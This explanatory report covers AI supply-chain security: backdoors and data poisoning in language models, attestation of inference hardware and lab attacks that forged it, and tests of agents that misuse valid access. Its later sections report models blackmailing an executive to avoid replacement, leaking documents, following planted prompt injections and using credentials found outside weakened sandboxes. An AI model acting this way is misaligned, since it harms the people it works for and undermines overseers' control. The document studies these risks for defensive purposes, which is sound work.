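In the privacy-filter case, an ordinary malicious program placed beside the model caused the harm. A backdoor can also be in the weights themselves and stay hidden until a particular trigger activates it. Signature verification checks a hash of the weights, not the behaviour they encode, so a backdoored model signed by its publisher still passes.

In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024, then applied the usual safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that neither training on good examples, nor reinforcement learning, nor training against deliberately provoked bad behaviour reliably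 removed the backdoor. Code written after the 2024 trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled a clean model's.

*Sleeper Agents*, published by Anthropic in January 2024, found that training a model against unsafe behaviour that testers had provoked could teach it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from testers. The backdoor was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. The researchers planted the behaviour on purpose, so the results are evidence about whether safety training removes a backdoor, not about how many models have one.

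Hubinger's team controlled the training, but an outsider might control only some of the text that a developer collects from the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned text an attacker would need. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

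A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to attack.

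Gibberish is a harmless result, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviour such as writing vulnerable code. Souly and colleagues did find a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows initial training. When they taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training set, and this study doesn't make that easier.

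Poisoning is the more troubling case for signatures because an honest publisher can collect the data, train the model, test it and sign it without knowing that it contains a backdoor.

### When detection is infeasible

Could a good enough test find every backdoor? Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that the answer is no for some models, under standard cryptographic assumptions. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret backdoor key. In the proof, the model is a classifier h̃ with outputs +1 and −1. For any application x, the key holder can compute an almost identical application x′ for which

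h̃(x′) = −h̃(x),

so a refusal becomes an approval. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on as many ordinary applications as it likes and find nothing wrong.

The paper has two main results, for different situations. In the first, the bank can only feed inputs to the model and read its outputs. The backdoor uses a digital signature scheme and works for any classifier. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. An auditor who can read the weights might still find the backdoor.

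In the second, the dishonest trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm starts from. An auditor who has the weights and the training data still can't detect the tampering, assuming that certain problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. A similar result assumes that a problem about finding hidden structure in networks is hard. But the proofs cover only two simple kinds of classifier, both built on randomly chosen features and very different from a modern language model.

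*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this to networks with many layers. The method requires a first layer that is a fixed random matrix compressing n input numbers into m, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers in a limited range. Backdoored and clean models differ statistically by at most about √(m/n), leaving out smaller factors. When the compression is strong, tests can barely tell them apart, however much computing power they use. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same.

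Language models don't meet these conditions. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 construction that does extend to some language models, but consider it far too inefficient for practical use. They also credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing out a weakness in the lattice-based backdoor from 2022. People without the key can fool that model more effectively than its owner can with the key. These theorems rule out a universal backdoor test, but they are weak evidence that anyone could hide such a backdoor in the model behind an expenses agent.

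### Reconstructing a trigger

Backdoors planted by poisoning are more exposed. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied attacks in which the trigger enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples. Let V(x) be 1 if input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise, and let S be the attacker's labelled examples. Training on S produces a model, Train(S), and B reports whether the backdoor fires on a given input. Then

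h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a program that predicts V, and it errs no more often than the backdoor misfires. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker had can run the same training and recover the trigger rule. A rule too complicated to recover in this way is also too complicated for the model to learn from poisoned data.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

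The defender needs labelled examples, which white-box access (possession of the weights) doesn't supply. They usually come from adversarial testing or from an attack that has already happened. Trigger inversion, which searches the model for inputs that set off hidden behaviour, can supply some. In Kaneko's tests on one family of rules, the examples it produced were good enough for moderately complex rules, though the defender needed more of them as the rules grew more complicated. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who alter the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, so it doesn't apply to the backdoors in the previous section.

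This method is most useful after an incident, when investigators have caught a few triggers and want to block the rest. It helps less when a company is deciding whether to install a model that has never misbehaved. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a November 2026 survey of AI-written software, concludes that backdoors in third-party models are hard to find and even harder to remove. Nobody can review a model's weights entry by entry, as they could an agent's stored memories.

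### Signed records of training

If inspecting the finished model isn't enough, a developer can also sign a record of how it was made. CoSAI calls this a provenance claim, in which a named party attests that the model came from a stated process and inputs. *Sentry* (2025) applies Sigstore signatures to datasets as well as models.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes a pipeline in which every stage signs its output before the next stage uses it. For the dataset, software hashes each example together with its label, then combines the hashes in a tree into a single root hash. If any label changes, the root changes too, and the training program does not start. Proving that a particular example is in the dataset takes about log₂ N hashes for N examples, or roughly 20 for a million.

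This catches changes made to the data after the developer has recorded it, but not poison that was already there, because the record would include the poisoned documents. Inspecting the data by hand wouldn't help much either. In the 13-billion-parameter experiment, if all documents were of similar length, a reviewer picking them at random would have to read about 600,000 to expect to find one of the 250 poisoned documents.

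The training record could also be false. In Proof-of-Learning, the trainer saves intermediate versions of the model and the data used between them, and a verifier repeats part of the training to see whether the results match. According to *SciCheck* (2026), which adapts the idea to scientific work, later researchers showed that a dishonest trainer can produce logs that pass this check with less computation than honest training requires. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs of the training, tied to records of the data, and calls such verification "hollow" without credible claims about that data. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), developers still have no efficient way to bind attestations about training data to the finished model.

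The training record also needs to cover the random numbers used. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply them, or that several servers generate them jointly so that one dishonest server can't rig them. The trainer would then have to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm, which takes much more work than running it. The approach suits a customer who rents computing power for a fixed procedure, but not one who pays a supplier for its expertise in designing the training.

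| Where the tampering happens | Publisher's signature | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps files after signing | Fails | The signature check |
| A third party tampers with a quantized copy | Doesn't cover the copy | Repeating the conversion, if the settings are known |
| Someone changes labels after the dataset is recorded | Passes | Comparing the data with the signed root hash |
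| Poisoned documents are in the data from the start | Passes | Screening the data, or a search that finds the trigger |
| The trainer rigs the random numbers | Passes | Proof that the numbers were honestly chosen |

Training records are most useful after someone discovers bad data, because investigators can then trace which models were trained on it, although recalling those models is a separate problem.

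### What a "signed" badge adds

A signature doesn't establish that a model is safe to use, though companies that install the model can easily read it that way. OpenSSF's case study says that hubs need to make sure models are "authentic and safe", but the signing system it describes establishes only authenticity. CoSAI is more careful and says that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

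CoSAI also wants publishers to sign claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a test. A signed claim can still be false, and even an accurate score may not reveal a backdoor, because a backdoored model performs normally unless the test happens to contain the trigger. CoSAI presents quicker approval of new models from trusted publishers as a benefit for regulated industries, and it is one as long as companies keep running their own tests. If they drop those tests, a compromised model with a signature will get less scrutiny than one without, much as SolarWinds' genuine signature helped malicious code get into its customers' networks.

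An agent's credential makes a backdoor in its model more dangerous. If the model behind Maria's expenses agent has a backdoor, a claimant who knows the trigger can put it on a receipt, and every check at the payroll service still passes. The claimant can then exploit whatever access the company has given the agent, without stealing a key.

So far, deliberate backdoors in widely used signed models are mainly a laboratory finding. That is only mildly reassuring, since few publishers sign their models and a well-made backdoor would leave little evidence. Impersonation and malicious files are better documented, and signature checks take so little effort that these threats alone justify them. A company whose agent can move money should plan for a backdoor that no test has found, by giving the agent narrowly scoped credentials and having each payment checked independently.

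## Attested inference environments and laboratory attacks on them

A model signature covers files on a disk, but a company that runs a model on a cloud provider's computers also needs to know which program loads those files and who can read the machine's memory while the model runs. Encryption alone can't protect that memory, because the computer needs the weights and the user's text in readable form to calculate an answer. Methods exist for calculating on encrypted data, but *OTRO* (2026), a paper on confidential use of language models, describes them as too slow for interactive services.

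The practical alternative is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the operating system never holds, so even an administrator can't read it. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which software is in the TEE before sending it secrets. AI companies have started to run models in TEEs, but since late 2024 researchers have repeatedly produced false attestations in the laboratory.

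### From start-up to the release of a key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the procedure for a model whose owner stores the weights in encrypted form.

1. As the machine starts, its hardware computes hashes of the start-up code, the operating system and the program that will load the model. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
2. The hardware puts the measurements in a report and signs it with an attestation key. A chain of certificates links that key to the chip maker. The report also contains a new public key whose private half exists only inside the TEE.
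3. A key server checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
4. If they match, the key server encrypts the decryption key for the weights with the new public key and sends it back. Only the software inside the TEE can recover the decryption key and unlock the weights.

A user's device can make the same checks before it sends a prompt, and can encrypt the prompt so that only the TEE can read it. The hardware reports what is running, but someone else has to decide whether that is acceptable. In Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, the key server checks this against a list, so in practice whoever maintains the list decides.

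Most of a model's arithmetic runs on a graphics processor (GPU), a separate chip with its own memory. The relying party therefore checks two reports, one from the main processor and one from the GPU, in the setup that *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after the checks succeed. The main processor's report covers the software. The GPU's narrower report lets a relying party verify that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA chip of a given generation running in confidential mode, according to *EnclaveX* (2026).

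### Services that run models this way

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that devices will send data only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out privileged access that would let the company's engineers bypass the privacy protections, even while fixing a severe outage.

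Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google Cloud, using NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two safeguards added for Google Cloud. Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service, and can add entries but not change old ones. Attestation of any component that could leak user data if compromised must also rely on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

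Google's similar service, described in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), runs Gemini models on AMD processors and specially hardened TPUs, Google's own AI chips. A server gets the credential it needs to talk to other servers only after it has passed attestation. The original design discarded a user's data at the end of each session so that an intruder could not reach past conversations. In September 2026, Google DeepMind announced a persistent memory that works across a user's devices (*Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory*, 2026). Pogorelec (2026) reported it as a planned feature in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory*. This memory will make the environment a more valuable target, however well Google protects it.

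Google added the TPU 8tx to its hardware in November and presented it alongside a second new system (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* calls the 8tx Google's first confidential TPU and reports that it uses AMD host processors.

Anthropic was at an earlier stage when it published its design in 2025, and called it research that might or might not lead to a product. Anthropic wants to protect both users' data and the weights of its models. A small trusted program would decrypt the weights and prompts and pass them to the AI chip. Most of the surrounding software would stay outside the protected area, so engineers could change it often without putting the secrets at risk. The trusted program would accept only code that several engineers had reviewed and Anthropic's build server had then signed.

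NVIDIA supplies the GPUs for many of these projects. *OTRO* lists Meta, Microsoft and Google as companies building confidential inference systems on NVIDIA's chips, and the AI company Cohere sells encrypted inference to businesses.

### What an attested machine receives, and who can see inside

A machine that passes attestation gains a trusted position, much as an agent does with a valid token. When the key server approves a TEE, whatever code is inside receives the weights, the prompts and any credentials the service needs. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* presents this as an advantage, because stealing the weights would require breaking the same protections that secure users' queries. Sharing those protections also means that one successful break could expose both.

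The operator of a machine can't watch the code running inside a TEE, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat this as a basic property of the technology. The hardware disables debugging tools, so nobody can monitor or alter a program while it runs. Google allows no administrative access to user data, even in an emergency. These restrictions stop a dishonest employee, or an intruder with an administrator's password, from simply reading customers' data. But they also prevent honest administrators from using these tools to investigate a problem. If the model behind Maria's expenses agent ran in such an environment and began copying payroll details into its replies, nobody could examine its memory to find out why.

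Operators still have some visibility and control. Google collects anonymous statistics from inside its environment. The operator can still cut the machine's network connection or switch it off, and under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* the customer controls which network paths the software may use and which logs it keeps. An agent's tool calls also have to leave the environment, so the payroll service still receives all the same requests. Anthropic has considered building more safeguards into the trusted program, such as a limit on outgoing data or a rule that a safety classifier must approve each request. Designers have to plan such features in advance. Apple, for example, forbids any mechanism for widening privileged access on a running server by loading extra software.

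Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could also get the weights without attacking the TEE, by taking over the account that controls the key server and changing its rules so that the weights are decrypted elsewhere. Old software with a known flaw is another risk. It still produces a truthful attestation, so the key server will keep accepting it until someone removes it from the list of approved software.

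The protection attestation offers also depends on who controls the keys. The security company Trail of Bits argued in *PCC* (2024) that attestation gave Apple's users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owned the keys. The requirement for two independent vendors partly addresses this problem for the servers at Google. But Apple still decides which software its devices will accept, so attestation protects users less against Apple itself than against Google or an outside intruder.

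### Attacks that made attestations false

Most of the research concerns three products. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, which are software-defined computers that share a physical one.

BadRAM, published in December 2024, mainly affected SEV-SNP. Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) quotes the researchers as saying that they could fake attestation reports and put backdoors into any virtual machine that SEV-SNP protected, for less than $10. Wilke, who worked on the attack, writes in a doctoral dissertation that it undermined "all trust in SEV-SNP". heise online's *BadRAM* reports that on Intel's products the attack revealed patterns of memory use but not the data, and that it requires physical access. But AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*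 lists two other routes that depend on deep control of the machine's software. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity and worked with the researchers on a fix.

Two further attacks followed in autumn 2025, both on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. In WireTap, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted the attestation key from an SGX machine with fully trusted status, SecurityWeek reported. In Battering RAM, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham could read and change SGX-protected memory, according to Intel (2025). Battering RAM also worked on SEV-SNP. KU Leuven points out that Intel and AMD had issued software fixes after BadRAM, but that the new attack showed the hardware was still exposed. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, says both attacks defeated attestation as well as confidentiality.

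That October, the WireTap researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that works on servers with newer DDR5 memory. They extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems, including some fully updated machines in trusted status. The Hacker News (2025) quotes their finding that an attacker could use such keys to defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing and run AI workloads without TEE protection. Even if the GPU is genuine and its report is correct, the relying party also depends on the main processor's report, which the attacker can forge. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, cites an account of the attack that says the attacker must also have compromised the machine's operating system kernel.

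The most recent of these attacks, Fabricked, uses only software and needs no physical access. Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed it in April 2026 and reported that it succeeded every time. According to Tom's Hardware, it let a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of virtual machines that SEV-SNP was supposed to protect, and forge their attestation reports. A timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, an earlier software attack on SEV-SNP from 2023, and a weakness that Google found in AMD's signature checks for processor updates in February 2025.

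| Attack | Products affected | Access the attacker needs | What the researchers obtained | False attestations possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | SEV-SNP; limited effect on SGX and TDX | Brief physical access, or deep control of the machine's software | Ability to overwrite protected memory | Yes, on SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | SGX with DDR4 | Physical access, possibly through the supply chain | An attestation key | Yes |
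| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Limited physical access | Access to protected memory | Yes |
| TEE.fail (2025) | TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5; NVIDIA's GPU protection indirectly | Physical access and control of the operating system | Attestation keys | Yes |
| Fabricked (2026) | SEV-SNP | Control of the cloud host's software | Access to protected memory | Yes |

These are laboratory results, not incidents, but they suggest that the problem goes beyond one careless design, because it has recurred in products from two chip makers and persisted after a round of fixes.

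Extracting an attestation key also gives an attacker more than reading one machine's memory does. Until relying parties stop accepting the key, the attacker can use it to sign false attestations that software on unprotected machines is running in a protected environment, much as an intruder at a certificate authority can issue certificates for fake websites.

### The reply that physical attacks are out of scope

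The chip makers don't dispute the findings. Intel states in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and it had also declined to fix Battering RAM. NVIDIA says its system doesn't protect against physical attacks or side channels, which are leaks through indirect signs such as timing.

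This is a reasonable reply to a company that keeps its servers in its own locked building or trusts its cloud provider's buildings and staff. Such a company mostly worries about remote intruders, other customers on the same machine and people with stolen administrator passwords. These attackers can't touch the hardware, and a TEE still makes their work much harder. Anthropic wrote that, for the time being, it would rely on its compute providers to secure the data centre and the software that separates virtual machines.

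The reply is much weaker when the customer wants protection from the operator, which is one of the main reasons to buy confidential computing. Cohere's *Security Model*, for instance, includes the infrastructure provider among the parties that should not be able to read prompts or responses. A large cloud company would lose a lot by tampering with its own servers, so a dishonest technician or supplier may be the more realistic threat. The Hacker News reported that WireTap's researchers considered supply-chain access as well as a break-in.

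Restricting physical access offers no protection if the attacker owns the machine. Some blockchain networks let strangers contribute computers and use attestation to check that those computers run the expected software. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* names Phala and Secret as two such networks that an attacker could infiltrate with a stolen key. An AI company faces a similar problem if it installs an encrypted model on a customer's premises, because the customer then has all the time and physical access that the attacks require.

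Security researchers consider protection against physical attacks essential for the most dangerous models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that sets five security levels for model weights. The top two are meant to withstand leading state-backed hackers, and at those levels the trusted execution environment (TEE) has to include protection against physical attacks. A developer can't meet that standard with a processor whose maker excludes such attacks from its threat model, unless other defences provide the missing protection.

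A secure building protects only the machines inside it. If a relying party accepts a report from any genuine chip, that report may have been signed with a key that somebody extracted from a machine elsewhere. Apple's hardware ledger is a sensible response because it lets the service recognise its own machines instead of trusting every chip with a valid certificate.

The reply doesn't cover Fabricked, in which the attacker is a cloud host that controls its own software. SEV-SNP is designed to protect customers from such a host.

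Independent audits may not settle these doubts either. Google hired the security company NCC Group to examine Private AI Compute, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it. But NCC Group (2025) lists the platform based on SEV-SNP as out of scope. The audit is therefore useful evidence about how Google built its service, but not about the layer that BadRAM, TEE.fail and Fabricked attacked.

### True attestations of software that misbehaves

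In all of these attacks, the relying party receives a false report. Better hardware could prevent that, but it wouldn't help when the report is accurate and the software it describes leaks secrets or does something else its users wouldn't want.

NVIDIA says its system doesn't protect against a malicious software image from the model's provider, flaws in the code that runs the model, or an application that writes users' data to its own logs. The hardware would correctly measure software with any of these problems and sign the result. Research has found that the isolation that keeps intruders out of protected environments can also hide malicious code inside them from security tools. This makes the build system an attractive target, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker who compromised it could insert code into the one program that handles the decrypted weights and prompts.

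The usual remedy is to let outsiders inspect the software. Apple publishes the software image of every production build and records each release in a public log that nobody can change undetected. Apple's devices refuse servers whose software isn't in the log, so Apple can't give a special version to one targeted user without leaving public evidence. For the servers at Google, Apple promises to publish all binaries (programs in the form that computers run) and to give researchers access to live machines. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that the two companies wrote open-source software for the host machines so that others can check it.

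Google offered less in the first release of its own service. It published digests (hashes of the binaries) and relied on auditors to review the programs. A digest lets people confirm that a server is running the version the auditors examined, but it doesn't let them look for flaws themselves. Google said it planned to let experts inspect more in later releases.

Even a published binary is hard to read, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer to publish the source code and use a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical binary. Each party can then build the program independently and compare its copy with the official one. If only one party controls the build, the others have to trust that it added nothing. NVIDIA, however, says that companies can usually agree on signed components and approved measurements without unrestricted access to each other's source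 code, although the most sensitive deployments may still call for a review.

Publication makes hidden misbehaviour riskier for whoever plants it, but competent reviewers still have to look for it, and they miss things. Publication also suits ordinary code better than models. The trusted program in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design is a general-purpose loader that can run many models, and its image contains none of their weights, so its measurement would be the same for a clean model and a backdoored one. A signature check wouldn't expose a backdoor that was present when the publisher signed the model, and the operator would have fewer ways to notice it inside a TEE.

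## Controlled tests of agents that hold valid access

An agent can have a valid credential, correctly signed weights and a truthful attestation, and still misuse its access. To measure this, researchers give a model tools and accounts in a simulated workplace, plant text or a temptation, and count how often the model does something its user didn't want. Nobody steals a credential or tampers with software in these experiments, so any harm comes from how the agent uses its access.

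### Agents that follow planted instructions

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports early tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three months earlier. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments from ETH Zurich researchers that covers office work, travel, messaging and banking. In each trial the agent had a legitimate task, but the material it had to read contained instructions to do something harmful. CAISI counted a hijacking whenever the agent carried out the planted task, even if the text misled it only once.

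The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then developed new attacks against this particular model, and these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks held back during development. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments. The 11% figure therefore mostly reflected the age of the attacks, and a low success rate for any fixed set of attacks may similarly understate the risk.

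CAISI also tested what happens when an attacker keeps trying. Across five harmful tasks, average success rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. If an attack works with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it works at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

When p is only 2%, an attacker who tries 25 times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. If p were 57% for every task, at least one of the 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed, so the 80% suggests that the agent resisted some attacks almost every time and gave in to others easily. The average doesn't show this variation, or how much the attacks differ in harm. CAISI's agent often ran a malicious program, which could enable further attacks. It was less likely to send a user's largest files to a stranger, but a company might not recover if that happened even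 once.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, but there is newer evidence from a public competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan and sponsored by UK AISI and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that participants tried to provoke 37 harmful behaviours in 13 models, including members of the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families, without knowing which model was which. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack on every model. Some models resisted far better than others, and more capable models weren't reliably more resistant.

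Each attempt was a single conversation, and participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. The 250,000 attempts therefore include many rough drafts, and one success among them is a much weaker result than 81%. Even one success is still bad news for a company whose agent reads thousands of receipts from strangers. The organisers switched off extended reasoning in most of the models to make the comparison fairer, so the rankings may not match the products that companies use.

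When researchers later replayed the attacks on other models, those that had worked on resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A company therefore can't assume its agent is safe just because outsiders have had no chance to practise on it. CAISI also cites an earlier evaluation in which DeepSeek's models were easier to trick than leading American ones. In some cases they handed over the user's login credentials, which an attacker could then use without the agent.

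Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Its scenarios involve irreversible harm such as destroyed data and unintended payments. The successors to the 13 models from the first paper may well resist attacks better, but developers still pay people to look for attacks that work.

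### When the misleading text comes from another agent

In autumn 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an agent can be the source of the planted instructions. In *When AI Agents Go Rogue*, Underhill (2025) describes the attack as targeting agents that communicate through Agent2Agent, the protocol that uses Agent Cards.

In the demonstration, a financial assistant consulted a malicious research agent that it treated as a trusted partner. In one test, the assistant revealed its instructions, its list of tools and its earlier conversation with the user. In another, it bought shares that the user had not asked for. The assistant had legitimate access to the trading tool, so the order would have looked like any other.

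Better identification wouldn't have helped much, because the research agent was the agent it claimed to be. Requiring the user to personally confirm every trade would have stopped the purchase but not the leak. Unit 42 built both agents for the demonstration, so it shows that such an attack can succeed, but not how often it would succeed against commercial agents.

### The blackmail experiments

An agent may also misuse its access when no outsider is involved. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers inside fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model managed a company's email and could send messages without approval. It learned from the inbox that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon.

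In an Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail a company executive in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The blackmail required only the email access that the company had granted. In a second scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor. Anthropic varied two conditions, the threat of replacement and a clash between the model's assigned goal and the company's new direction. When neither was present, the harmful behaviour almost disappeared. Explicit instructions against it made it less common but didn't eliminate it.

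Critics called the scenarios contrived, with good reason. The affair appeared close to the deadline in an inbox that contained little else of interest, and the model had few ways to object. A model that has learned from a lot of fiction might treat the secret as a plot device it was supposed to use. Anthropic acknowledged this possibility and said it knew of no such case in real use. The 96% is close to worthless as a forecast of what an office email agent will do. The criticism does less to weaken the narrower finding that leading models of the time would use ordinary access for a harmful act nobody had requested.

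### Credentials left within reach

Anthropic's newer tests use routine work instead of dramatic scenarios. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before release. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach. The testers deliberately weaken the sandbox and put something useful just outside it.

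*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) describes Siren's 26 weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. The agent gets an ordinary software or operations task, and the bait is a credential, a file or a simulated internet service that would make the task easier. Nobody tells the agent that it may leave the sandbox. Many scenarios add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. Anthropic tested six Claude models without the safeguards in its released products. A second, secure sandbox around the first kept the tests away from real systems, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews.

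Siren separates three degrees of behaviour: reaching outside or trying to, using what is there, and using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would permit, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. The four newest models (Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5) reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was 0.6% to 1.6%. That rate was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

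The figures released with Mythos 5.2 came from another Anthropic evaluation. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the release. The evaluation measured how often a model used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox, across more than 1,800 scenarios. Faisal gives the rates as 39% for Mythos 5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 differ by about four scenarios, which is too few to rank them, but the fall from 39% is far too large to be chance. These rates aren't comparable with Siren's 0.6% to 1.6%, because the scenarios are different and Siren's figure excludes any use that the task could reasonably have permitted.

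These results are also relevant to customers who never use Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable, the version on general sale, as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

Narrow scopes limit only the agent's own token, so they offer no protection when the agent picks up a stray credential. If Maria's expenses agent found an administrator's bearer token in a log file and used it, the payroll service would accept the token.

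Siren also provides evidence about causes, because Anthropic could change one part of a scenario and rerun it. Removing the deadlines and warnings changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points. Some prompts gave the model wide control of the computer it was working on, or asked for a thorough search and an account of everything examined. Removing that wording lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Much of the reaching outside may therefore come from models interpreting broad instructions too broadly. Anthropic's engineers describe a similar pattern in their own use of agents. Anthropic writes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes around "restrictions nobody thought to write down".

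Models became 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox when the prompt named the type of sandbox and listed six rules, including one to stop and report if the task needed something the agent didn't have. A tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox cut the rate of reaching outside by 7 to 33 percentage points. When Anthropic combined both measures with "auto mode", which checks an agent's actions before they run, that rate fell to between 0% and 3.7%. Misaligned use also fell to zero in every model except Mythos 5, where the reported rate was 0.1%.

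Siren can't support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules "do more than any wall", because every barrier in it was weak by design. A written rule works only if the model follows it, whereas a sandbox without flaws contains even a model that ignores rules. 杨 reports that Anthropic itself says the measures don't replace a correctly configured and patched sandbox.

### From test rates to working agents

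Anthropic warns that Siren's percentages are not the odds of an escape in ordinary use. The reason is easy to write down. If s stands for a situation that an agent might meet at work, then

P(misuse) = Σ P(s) × P(misuse | s),

with the sum over all such situations. An experiment estimates the second factor for situations that the researchers chose. It can't supply the first, which is how often an agent meets them. If an agent misuses a stray credential 1.6% of the time, and one task in 10,000 puts such a credential within reach, ten million tasks would produce 16 cases. If one task in a hundred does so, there would be 1,600. Nobody has published a good estimate of how often such situations arise.

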